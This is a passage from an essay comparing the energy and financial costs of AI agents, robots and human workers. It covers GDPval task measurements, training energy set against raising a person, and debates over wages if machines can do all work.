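At $0.10 per kWh, 0.12 kWh of electricity costs 1.2 cents, or about two cents with the data-centre overheads. Almost all of the $1.92 is rent for the chips. The team used Amazon's price of $63.30 an hour for a server with eight H200s, or about $7.90 per chip. An average task used the equivalent of 15 minutes on one chip.

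Owning the chips could be much cheaper. On the assumptions used earlier, an H100 costs about 75 cents an hour to own and power, so 15 minutes costs less than 20 cents. An H200 costs more than an H100, but probably not ten times more.

AI is already far cheaper than people for office work. Even at Amazon's price, GLM cost about $1.04 for each hour of expert work it replaced, while the experts' time was worth about $40 an hour at median wages. Robots are only starting to match the cost of factory workers. On the late-2026 estimate, a humanoid robot costs roughly $49 for each hour of human work.

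Zeinali and colleagues' $1.92 excludes expert review, coordination, legal liability and the cost of adopting the system, all of which an employer would also pay for. If a reviewer earning $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each result, that adds $10 per task, about five times the running cost and roughly 800 times the cost of the electricity.

### A more efficient model can be a worse buy

The team compared GLM 5.2 with four other open models, which they ran on eight H100s:

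| Model | Value of work per task | Running cost | Time | Energy | Net value per MJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 | $1.92 | 22.7 min | 0.430 MJ | $168 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $67.81 | $4.12 | 51.0 min | 0.516 MJ | $123 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $41.38 | $0.86 | 7.7 min | 0.097 MJ | $418 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $39.73 | $1.98 | 22.2 min | 0.137 MJ | $276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $35.88 | $1.12 | 15.3 min | 0.103 MJ | $336 |

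Gemma has by far the highest net value per joule. But an employer who chose it over GLM would save less than one cent on electricity per task and lose about $32 of net value. Electricity would have to cost about $340 per kWh for the savings to make up for that loss. Value per joule is the right measure for someone with a fixed supply of energy and plenty of tasks, because the energy used for one GLM task is enough for more than four Gemma tasks, worth about $180 in total.

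Running cost is a poor guide to energy use because cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, whether the chips are heavily used or idle. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, costs about the same as GLM and takes about the same time, but uses 68 percent less energy.

Energy use and cost depend as much on the equipment as on the model. Qwen finished 22 percent sooner on eight H100s than on one, but it used more than three times the energy, and the running cost rose from $0.71 to $4.12 per task. The value of its work barely changed. So there is no single figure for energy per task, even for one model doing one set of tasks.

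Energy varied much less between kinds of work than value did. Across 13 groups of occupations, GLM used between 0.23 and 0.60 MJ per task, while the average value of its work ranged from $25 in sales to $207 in architecture and engineering. Its success rate was 96 percent in personal services, such as planning travel itineraries, and 28 percent in healthcare. The figures for individual groups are very uncertain because there were only five tasks per occupation, but they suggest that the success rate and the wage affect where AI is economical far more than energy does.

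### When the expert also uses AI

Many professionals now use AI, so comparing AI only with experts who work without it would often understate the competition it faces. Zeinali and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, with work by a different group of experts who had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through its chat website.

Measured against these experts, GLM's net value fell by 70 percent, from $168 to $50 per megajoule and from $72 to about $21.50 per task. One reason is that GLM matched the assisted experts' work only about half as often. The assisted experts also took about 23 percent less time, so there was less time to save.

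GLM still earned more than ten times its running cost, and when it matched an expert assisted by Claude, it took 84 percent less time. The comparison also doesn't fully separate human from machine labour, because the expert's energy use now includes some of Claude's electricity.

Reliability was a bigger problem. The team ran every task four times, at a total cost of $7.92. When they counted only tasks on which at least three of the four runs matched an unassisted expert, the work was worth $71.53. When the runs had to match an expert using AI, it was worth $7.71, slightly less than it cost. An employer who needs dependable results at that higher standard would gain nothing from using GLM on its own.

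Running GLM four times on each task raises the value of its work from $74.19 to $93.42 per task, if one success is enough. The three extra runs cost $6.00, including about four cents of electricity, which leaves a gain of $13.23. But someone has to identify the successful result, and that person's time could easily cost more than the gain.

### Can an AI judge these tasks?

The results depend heavily on Gemini's verdicts. Human experts reviewed 32 of the comparisons and agreed with Gemini on 23 of them, or 72 percent. Two other AI judges gave the same verdict as Gemini 74 and 77 percent of the time. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because people also disagree with each other about such work. But 32 comparisons are too few to rule out the possibility that Gemini favours AI.

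If the judge was too lenient and GLM's true success rate was 40 percent instead of 58, each success would take about 1.1 MJ before overheads, roughly as much as the expert's body uses. The financial result would still hold, because $1.92 is tiny compared with the value of the work even at that success rate.

Valuing every loss at zero can understate or overstate the value of AI's work. It gives no credit for a flawed draft that may still save an expert an hour. It also ignores the harm from errors, and a wrong figure in a set of accounts can cost far more than the accountant's time. Ignoring this harm seems the more serious problem when nobody checks the work.

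The dollar figures also measure wages saved, not sales or profits. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the right files, whereas professionals spend much of their day finding out what needs doing.

### Energy per word

Comparing energy use per word favours AI more strongly. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that people talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. At two tokens per word, 12 language models running on Nvidia chips used less than that.

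This result differs from the GDPval result partly because of what is counted. Olin-Ammentorp counts the brain's full 20 watts as energy used for speech, even though the brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body, because a person can't switch those functions off. The models' low figures come from chips that serve many users at once, and those figures exclude the energy used for training.

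Energy per word is a poor guide to the energy that a finished job takes, because both experts and agents spend most of their energy reading, planning and checking. Talking is about the fastest way a person produces words, and professional work is much slower. In the 3.2 hours that an expert spent on a typical successful GDPval task, the expert's brain used enough energy to speak about 38,000 words. GLM's 0.430 MJ would cover about 72,000 words at the same energy per word, but the result was usually a single document or spreadsheet.

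### From a chat query to an agent run

Published figures for the energy used by a single chatbot query are very low. Garland and Heneghan cite 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for Google's median Gemini text prompt and Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. A human brain uses 0.34 Wh in about a minute, and the whole body uses that much in 12 seconds. If the answer saves someone a few minutes of work, the query uses far less energy than the person would have used in that time.

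But in Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the most demanding 10 percent of requests use about 60 percent of the electricity. A single prompt can also trigger many hidden calls to the AI model. Garland and Heneghan estimate that multiplying the energy of a typical query by the number of prompts gives a total about 3.4 times too low at today's usage, and that it could be about 15 times too low by 2030.

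Even the corrected totals are small for an organisation. AI use at a university with 20,000 students is estimated at 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, which is less than 1 kWh per student and costs about $1,700 at $0.10 per kWh. In the heavy-use scenario for 2030, the estimate is 287 megawatt-hours, or about $29,000.

Agents use more energy and money because they work in loops. They call the model, run a tool, read the result and call the model again. Each call includes much of what came before. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found agentic coding takes 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat.

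In *AgentDecarbonizer*, Yan, Li and Liu (2026) recorded how many tokens an agent running on GPT-5.4 used on each of 60 tasks, such as summarising research papers and building websites. The totals ranged from 52,000 to 8.4 million. More than 99 percent were input tokens, and the system had already processed and stored about 95 percent of those. Reusing stored tokens takes much less energy than processing new ones, so an agent's energy use grows more slowly than its token count.

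They could not meter OpenAI's servers, so they estimated the energy. They started from an earlier estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long, difficult GPT-5 prompt, and divided it between input and output using OpenAI's prices. Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, so they assumed that output tokens also take six times the energy. Stored tokens cost a tenth as much as ordinary input, and they treated the energy the same way. For the average mix of tokens, their figures imply about 360 Wh per million tokens:

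| AI work | Energy | Time for a 100 W body to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat query (company figures) | 0.24–0.34 Wh | 9–12 seconds |
| Smallest agent task (estimated) | about 19 Wh | 11 minutes |
| Long GPT-5 prompt (estimated) | 33.8 Wh | 20 minutes |
| Average GDPval task, GLM 5.2 (measured) | 119 Wh | 1.2 hours |
| Largest agent task (estimated) | about 3 kWh | 30 hours |

The largest agent task uses roughly 10,000 times as much energy as a chat query, so a statement about "AI's energy use" means little unless it specifies which one it describes. The 3 kWh estimate for the largest task is also much less certain than the GDPval figure, because it is inferred from prices, which reflect competition and profit margins as well as energy. If the estimate is right, the task would have to replace about 30 hours of a person's work to match the body's energy use, though its electricity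 would cost only 30 cents.

### A coding study that favours people

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They compared people with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on 12 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. AI-assisted coding used 20 to 44 times as much energy as manual coding, 33 times on average.

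GPT-4 had up to five tries at each problem. If they all failed, a person gave it a written hint and up to three more tries. Even then, it left half of the problems unfinished, and the study assumes that a programmer completed them. The repeated queries account for nearly 99 percent of the energy used in the AI-assisted route.

The ratio is huge mainly because of what the study counts. For the human, it counts only a laptop drawing about 4 watts, and no energy for the programmer's brain, body or education. Zeinali and colleagues assume 30 watts for a laptop alone. For the AI, the study counts 11 Wh per query, of which 8.8 Wh is a share of the energy used to train the model.

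We can recalculate the totals for the 12 problems under other boundaries, adding 100 watts for the programmer in both routes:

| What counts | Energy of the AI-assisted route, relative to the manual route |
|---|---|
| Laptop; queries with training (as in the study) | 33 times |
| Laptop; queries without training | 7 times |
| Laptop and body; queries with training | 2.1 times |
| Laptop and body; queries without training | 0.9 times |

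The two routes use about the same energy when the comparison includes the programmer's body but not training. When it includes neither, AI still uses more, and this is the right comparison if the only question is how much extra electricity to buy.

The energy per query is a rough estimate. Cheung and colleagues took their figure for running the model, 2.2 Wh per query, from a blog post. It is about six or seven times the figure Altman later gave for ChatGPT. To include training, they divided the training energy by a guess at how many queries GPT-4 would ever answer. The tasks also suited people well, since contest programmers practise solving short, clearly defined problems quickly. The study is therefore weak evidence that programmers are 33 times as efficient as AI, although it is good evidence that repeated failures waste energy.

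### Cheaper answers and dearer models

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about 30 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question. At $0.10 per kWh, $0.0004 buys 4 Wh of electricity, which a human brain uses in 12 minutes. Unless OpenAI sells below cost, each answer must use less than 4 Wh.

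*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did, and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Other price data, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, show a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year. Even if the price falls only fivefold a year, work that costs $1.92 today would cost less than 2 cents in three years.

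The energy AI needs for a given level of performance is probably falling more slowly than the price, because part of the price fall comes from competition, which reduces profit margins without saving electricity. Better algorithms seem to make models about three times as efficient each year. If chips also double in efficiency every 2.7 years, the energy needed falls to about a quarter each year.

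Running the newest models is becoming more expensive, even as work that models could already do last year gets cheaper. The price of running a frontier model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer before they answer. Companies pay more for models that can do work no earlier model could.

Further price cuts would make little difference to most GDPval tasks. If GLM's running cost fell tenfold, an employer would save $1.73 on a task worth $74. They would matter more for low-paid work and long agent runs, where the running cost can be a large share of the work's value.

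### The cost of an hour of agent time

An agent-hour is one AI agent working for an hour. Its cost is the agent's running cost divided by its running time. For the five models in the GDPval experiment, this ranges from about $4.40 to $6.70, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. In an hour of running time, GLM successfully did work that had taken experts about 4.9 hours, so an agent that costs $5 an hour can replace nearly $200 of expert labour in that time.

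At these prices, the number of agents could depend more on the supply of chips than on what employers would pay. Epoch AI used agent-hour costs, chip-memory supply and speed tests to estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models (*Economic impact of AI*). With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

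If 33 million agents ran nonstop for a year, they would work as many hours as about 145 million people in full-time jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general. These figures measure how many agents could run, but not whether they could do the jobs.

### Cheap attempts and finished work

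In November 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do its employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The two models in the title rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability, so no one could have fixed the problem by paying for a better model.

An October round of the same test used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results as it would a colleague's. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

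GLM 5.2, a weaker model, matched experts on more than half of the GDPval tasks. Epoch's tasks are probably harder because they leave more for the worker to find out, and its staff know exactly what they want. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample. A report that meets 65 percent of the requirements may still save a colleague a lot of time, but a manager can't publish it until someone finishes it.

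Results are similar for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best model, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 percent of the projects. The next best, Opus 4.8, succeeded on 8.3 percent.

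A simple formula shows how success rates affect cost:

cost per accepted task = (running cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Suppose each attempt costs $1.92 to run and $10 to check:

| Success rate | Cost per accepted task | If running the model were free |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8%, as on the Remote Labor Index | $75 | $63 |
| 58%, as GLM 5.2 on GDPval | $21 | $17 |

Raising the success rate from 15.8 to 58 percent saves $54 per accepted task, while making the model free saves only $12. Real freelance projects would cost more to run and check than this example assumes, but the same reasoning applies whenever checking the work costs more than running the model. At today's prices, people keep most of this work because AI often fails at it. The costs of electricity and chip rental have little effect.

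That protection may not last. When the Remote Labor Index launched in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, less than a sixth of Fable 5's rate. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

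## What does it cost to produce and maintain a worker?

Feeding a person from birth to the age of 20 takes about 17,500 kWh of food energy. Training a leading AI model takes nearly 18,000 times as much, but that energy can be spread across a million copies of the model, whereas each person has to grow up and go to school separately. Machines therefore compare well as a way to produce more workers, but people do better when the workers already exist, because leaving them idle does not recover the energy used to raise them.

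### Altman's remark

Sam Altman drew public attention to this comparison at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that the interviewer had cited claims that a single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times. Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", since people need about 20 years of life and food before they become smart. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

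*Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman thought it fairest to leave out training on both sides and compare the energy a trained model and an adult use to answer the same question. He said AI had probably already caught up on that measure. The GDPval results roughly support him if we count the energy used by the expert's whole body, but not if we count only the brain.

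Many of the objections were moral. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* quotes replies that called the remark "dystopian" and "antihuman". It also says that no regulations require data centres to disclose their energy and water use, so outsiders struggle to check the industry's claims about itself.

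The moral objection also affects the calculation, because parents do not raise children mainly to supply labour. A child's food supports 20 years of life as well as a future career, so counting all of that food as a cost of work overstates the cost. The point about evolution is weak because AI models learn from text that people wrote, so any human history included in the human total should be included in the AI total too.

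### The energy in an upbringing

The energy needed to raise a person depends heavily on the accounting boundary:

| What counts | Energy over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Body, 100 W | 17,500 kWh |
| Average US electricity use | 250,000 kWh |
| Average share of world energy use, 2,500 W | 440,000 kWh |
| Average US use of all energy | 1.6 million kWh |

The first figure is slightly too high, because small children use less than 100 watts. The electricity figure comes from *The Energy Footprint of Humans and Large Language Models*, a 2024 article by the computer scientist Carlos Baquero in Communications of the ACM. The average American uses about 12,500 kWh of electricity a year, including a share of what factories and offices use, and Baquero multiplied this by 20. He notes that the total would be much lower in other countries.

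The last row uses his figure of nearly 80,000 kWh a year for all forms of energy. Both American figures give a child the same share as an adult who drives to work, so they are probably also too high for childhood alone.

### The energy in a trained model

Olin-Ammentorp's comparison, mentioned earlier, equates 25 years of human metabolism with training a model of about 10 billion parameters. At 100 watts, a body uses 21,900 kWh in 25 years. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) reports that training four versions of Noor, an Arabic language model, took 41,600 kWh, with 55 percent going to the largest. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, therefore took about 23,000 kWh, so the comparison holds well in this case.

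But the number of parameters is not enough to predict training energy. The amount of text matters just as much, as a standard approximation shows:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Noor's developers trained it on 150 billion tokens, and developers now commonly use trillions. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), the smaller base model in the Olmo 3 family took 315,000 kWh, though it has only 7 billion parameters. That is about as much energy as 14 people's bodies use in 25 years.

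Olin-Ammentorp attributes the brain's advantage partly to selective learning. An experience changes only the relevant parts of the brain, while standard AI training adjusts all of a model's parameters using all the data.

The next table compares several models with a 20-year upbringing:

| Model | Energy | Upbringings, food only | Upbringings, US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor 13B | 23,000 kWh | 1.3 | 0.1 |
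| Olmo 3 7B, base model | 315,000 kWh | 18 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.07 million kWh | 61 | 4 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 5 million kWh | 290 | 20 |
| Olmo 3, whole project | 12.3 million kWh | 700 | 49 |
| Grok 4, final training | 310 million kWh | 17,700 | 1,240 |

*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, estimates the figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. It assumes that the chips ran at half their maximum power. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives the figure for Apertus 1.0, a Swiss model.

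Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. To estimate the energy used, Epoch assumed that the chips drew three-quarters of their maximum power, then roughly doubled the total for other computer hardware and added a fifth for cooling and power conversion. The energy estimate is uncertain because the number of chip-hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

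Training newer models probably takes more energy than the 310 million kWh used for Grok 4. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If that trend has continued, a run as long as Grok 4's would now use at least 600 million kWh. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, puts the largest run in Epoch's database at over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. At 100 megawatts, a run would take about four months to use as much energy as Grok 4's.

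The final training run is also only part of the work. In 2024 Baquero estimated that training Llama 3 used slightly over 500,000 kWh and compared this to the energy needed to raise two Americans, but he left out earlier experiments. For Olmo 3, the final runs used 1.95 million kWh and the whole project used 12.3 million. Experiments and failed runs took 82 percent of the computing time, not counting the generation of training data.

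Final training runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three large AI companies, according to work that Morrison and colleagues cite. If the same is true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took 1.3 to 3.1 billion kWh. Some of that research would also have helped with later models.

### How copying changes the comparison

Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the file to another computer for almost nothing. Every copy has the same skills, so the training energy per worker is simple to calculate:

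training energy per copy = total training energy ÷ number of copies

If a million copies of Grok 4 run at once, each copy's share of the energy used in final training is 310 kWh, about what a human body uses in four months. If we count 3.1 billion kWh for its whole development, each share is 3,100 kWh, less than a fifth of the food energy in a 20-year upbringing. With 1,000 copies, each share of whole development would be 3.1 million kWh, almost twice the energy of an American upbringing on the widest count.

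Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human body uses that much energy in 22 seconds.

People cannot copy what they know in this way. A teacher can teach 30 pupils at once and a book can reach millions, but each person still has to spend years learning, so a second surgeon takes about as long to train as the first.

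Models go out of date much sooner than people. Suppose a company always runs a million copies of its model and replaces the model every year, using 3.1 billion kWh to develop each new one. Over a 40-year human career, development would use 124,000 kWh for each of the million copies running at a time. That is seven times the food energy used in raising a child, but only half the electricity used in raising one in America.

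On the other hand, a copy can work far more hours than a person. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the food eaten before the age of 20 comes to 0.22 kWh per working hour. For a copy that runs all year, the development energy comes to 0.35 kWh per hour. GLM 5.2 did 4.9 hours of successful expert work per hour on GDPval. If a copy works that fast, its development energy falls to 0.07 kWh for each hour of human work.

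### The money cost of raising a worker

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income family would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015 up to the age of 17. That is roughly $320,000 in today's money. American public schools spend about $17,000 a year on each pupil, which adds $221,000 over 13 years. The total is around $540,000, not counting university or the parents' unpaid time.

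Spread over 80,000 working hours, $540,000 comes to almost $7 an hour. But families and schools spend the money decades before most of the work gets done. Recovering it with interest at 3 percent a year would take about $16 per working hour. Owners have to recover the cost of a chip or a robot within a few years, so interest adds much less to it.

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, enough to raise and educate about 900 Americans. Divided among a million copies, that is $490 per copy. If the final training run was only a tenth of the total development cost, each copy's share rises to $4,900, still less than 1 percent of the cost of raising and educating one American.

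### The upkeep cost of a person

An adult also has to stay alive, and the cost of that depends on the standard of living:

| Standard of living | Cost per year | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 kcal a day of bulk wheat | $64 | 3 cents |
| 2,400 kcal a day of shop-bought rice | $490 | 24 cents |
| World Bank extreme poverty line, $3 a day | $1,100 | 55 cents |
| US poverty guideline, single adult | $16,000 | $8 |

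The wheat and rice prices are the round figures used earlier, and nobody could stay healthy for long on either food alone. By coincidence, the wheat costs as much per working hour as the electricity for a 300-watt robot. The World Bank adjusts its poverty line for local prices, so $3 means what $3 would buy in the United States. In poor countries, the same goods usually cost less than $3 at market exchange rates.

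A worker who earns only enough to survive cannot support a child. Raising someone for 20 years at $3 a day costs $21,900, or 27 cents for each hour of their later working life. Interest at 3 percent raises this to 64 cents an hour. A workforce living at the extreme poverty line would therefore need about $1.20 an hour to feed itself and raise its replacements. Supporting people in old age would cost more.

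### Making chips and robots

Researchers usually measure the impact of making AI chips by greenhouse gas emissions rather than energy. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) add up the emissions from making the processor, the memory and everything else on the card. Their formula gives about 197 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, three-quarters of it from the memory.

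Other estimates range from 164 kilograms, in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), to about 456 kilograms, based on Morrison and colleagues' hourly figure over four years. Generating 500 to 1,400 kWh of electricity on the Texas grid, which powered most of the work on Olmo 3, would cause the same emissions. An H100 at full power uses that much in one to three months. Emissions are an imperfect guide to energy use because chip factories also release other greenhouse gases.

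Manufacturing is therefore a small part of the lifetime footprint of a chip that runs on an ordinary grid. In the Olmo 3 project, manufacturing caused about 4 percent of emissions. That share would be higher in a data centre with low-carbon electricity. Morand and colleagues also found that the emissions from making a card had risen since 2013, while metal depletion had stayed roughly constant.

Robots are harder to assess. IEEE RAS's *How Green Is Your Robot?* describes a proposed score from 0 to 100 that would cover materials, energy use and repairability, but its designers have not settled how much each factor should count. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) explains that materials matter a lot because the energy needed to extract and process them varies widely, and also depends on whether the metal is recycled. Aluminium made from ore takes roughly 55 kWh per kilogram,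 while steel takes less than 10.

As a rough illustration, suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid takes an average of 50 kWh per kilogram to make, including its battery and electronics. The total is 3,000 kWh, or 0.25 kWh per hour over the 12,000-hour life assumed earlier. That is close to both the 0.3 kWh the robot uses each hour it runs and the 0.22 kWh of childhood food per hour of a person's later work. If the robot wore out after a year, manufacturing would take 0.75 kWh per hour, more than twice as much as running it.

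### Wear, repair and replacement

People usually last much longer than machines. Morrison and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts four years, and the Lucie study spreads the footprint of its computing hardware over ten years. There is less evidence on humanoid robots, but Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware* says that their actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life.

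Owners may also replace chips that still work. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a chip four years newer would do the same work on about a quarter of the electricity. Replacing an H100 with such a chip would save about 0.5 kWh an hour, and within four months the savings would offset the energy used to make the new chip.

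The financial case for replacing the old chip is weaker. Half a kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents, while an H100's purchase price, spread over five years, comes to 68 cents an hour. An owner with spare power and space would do better to keep the old chip running and buy a new one as well. If the data centre cannot get more power, replacing the old chip makes more sense.

Bodies repair much of their own damage, but people also need doctors, medicines and sick leave. Americans spend about $15,000 per person on health care each year, or $7.50 per working hour. This is close to the $8.33 an hour for maintenance in the robot estimate. Health care for working-age adults costs less than that average, and it costs far less in poor countries.

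A technician can replace a robot's broken arm in an afternoon, while a serious injury can end a person's career. People also need support after they stop working. Twenty years of retirement at the US poverty guideline costs $320,000, which adds $4 to each hour of a 40-year career.

### Existing workers and new workers

Economists call money that nobody can recover a sunk cost, and say that it should not affect decisions about what to do next. The cost of raising a 30-year-old is sunk. If a society will feed and house that person whether or not they work, their upkeep should not affect the decision to employ them either. The relevant costs are the extra cost of the work and the opportunity cost of the person's time.

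The cost of producing a new worker is not yet sunk, so all of it counts. The two decisions can have opposite answers. For one hour of the expert office work in GDPval, the energy looks like this:

| Source of the work | What counts | Energy per hour of expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Existing person | 30 W laptop | 0.03 kWh |
| New person | Laptop, food before age 20, and all food in working years | 0.69 kWh |
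| Existing AI model | Electricity with data-centre overheads | 0.09–0.12 kWh |
| New AI model | The same, plus development and chip manufacturing | 0.16–0.20 kWh |

The existing person uses the least energy, because thinking hard takes hardly more than resting. The new person uses the most, at least three times as much as the new AI model. These figures assume the model takes 3.1 billion kWh to develop and runs as a million copies for a year at GLM's speed. With 100,000 copies, development alone would take about 0.72 kWh per hour of expert work, and the new person would use slightly less energy than the new model.

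The same reversal can happen with money. The improved $25,000 robot described earlier, which works at human speed, costs $8 an hour in the United States. That is more than the cost of using an existing adult who would otherwise be idle, which is almost nothing extra to society. But it is a third of the cost of a new American worker, which is about $24 an hour ($16 for upbringing and schooling and $8 for upkeep at the poverty guideline). The late-2026 robot, at $49 an hour, costs more than either worker.

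In a low-income country, people can have the advantage over robots in both comparisons. A new worker living at the extreme poverty line costs about $1.20 an hour, while the improved robot costs $7.

Machines have sunk costs as well. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system that runs a 70-billion-parameter language model on second-hand graphics chips costing $60 each. The paper counts no new manufacturing emissions from reusing the chips, because those emissions occurred when the chips were made. Similarly, the owner of an idle H100 gains from any job that pays more than the 7 cents an hour it costs to power the chip. If AI companies build too many chips, existing people will have to compete with machines whose owners have already paid for them.

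Training decisions fall between the two cases. When a hospital decides whether to train a 25-year-old as a radiologist, the cost of raising the trainee is sunk, but the cost of specialist training is not. If AI might do the job before that training pays for itself, the hospital could reasonably keep all its current radiologists and train no more.

People's advantage from sunk costs also fades over time. Almost everyone working today will have retired within 50 years, and families and governments have not yet paid for most of the education of the workers who might replace them.

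## If machines can do all work, what sets a human wage?

If machines could do everything people do, an employer would pay a person no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. This maximum wage would fall as machines got cheaper. At late-2026 prices, it would be about $3 an hour for mental work, if one H100 chip can match a brain, and about $19 an hour for manual work. Economists disagree about whether such wages would buy more or less than today's wages do.

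### Why a worse worker can still have a job

Suppose a company has one machine and one employee. In an hour, the machine can make 10 designs or pack 20 orders. The employee can make one design or pack 10 orders, so the machine is better at both jobs. Designs sell for $8 each, and the company has to pack 10 orders an hour.

If the machine spends half an hour packing the orders, it makes five fewer designs, which costs the company $40. The employee can pack them instead and free the machine to make designs for the whole hour, so the company gains by paying the employee up to $40 an hour. The employee could earn $8 an hour selling designs on their own, so the wage should end up between $8 and $40.

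Economists say that the employee has a comparative advantage in packing, because in the time each takes to pack an order, the employee could produce only a tenth of a design, while the machine could produce half of one. David Ricardo used this idea two centuries ago to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

The employee earns this much only because the machine is scarce. Suppose the company can rent a second machine for $15 an hour. That machine packs the 10 orders in half an hour, for $7.50, so the company will not pay the employee more than that. The employee can no longer earn more by selling designs, because rivals with rented machines push the price of a design down to $1.50. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, an hour of the employee's packing is worth 50 cents.

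The employee's comparative advantage in packing stays the same throughout. This advantage determines which job the employee does, but the cost of renting the machine determines the wage.

### Maxwell Tabarrok's case for human labour

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argues that AGI will not make human labour worthless. He says that over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better communications have forced low-skilled workers to compete with vastly more people, many of them better at every task. Low-skilled workers' incomes still rose. A skilled person cannot work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so some assembly work is left for others. Tabarrok expects AI systems to face similar limits.

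Tabarrok also points out that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. Automation makes people richer, and they spend some of the extra money on things that still need human labour. He blames the recent fall in labour's measured share on statistics that miss benefits such as employer health insurance. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which defines labour's share to include benefits, cites official US figures showing that it fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. The paper also estimates that more automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share further, because a smaller share of a larger total can be more money.

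The usual reply to Tabarrok is that companies can copy AI until it is no longer scarce. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his follow-up essay, *What about the horses*, estimates that a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes to produce. Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. Another reader of Tabarrok notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet, even though everyone has a comparative advantage in something.

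In the follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) puts less weight on comparative advantage. He now thinks wages grew mainly because technology and investment outpaced the growth in the number of workers. He also argues that AI is an imperfect substitute for people because it does not replace them at the same rate in every job. If an AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people and AI can produce more by specialising. He adds that people will own the AI and can spend the profits on goods and services that other people provide.

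Tabarrok says he would be proved wrong in the worst case for workers, where fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence would replace people in many jobs without adding much to economic growth.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

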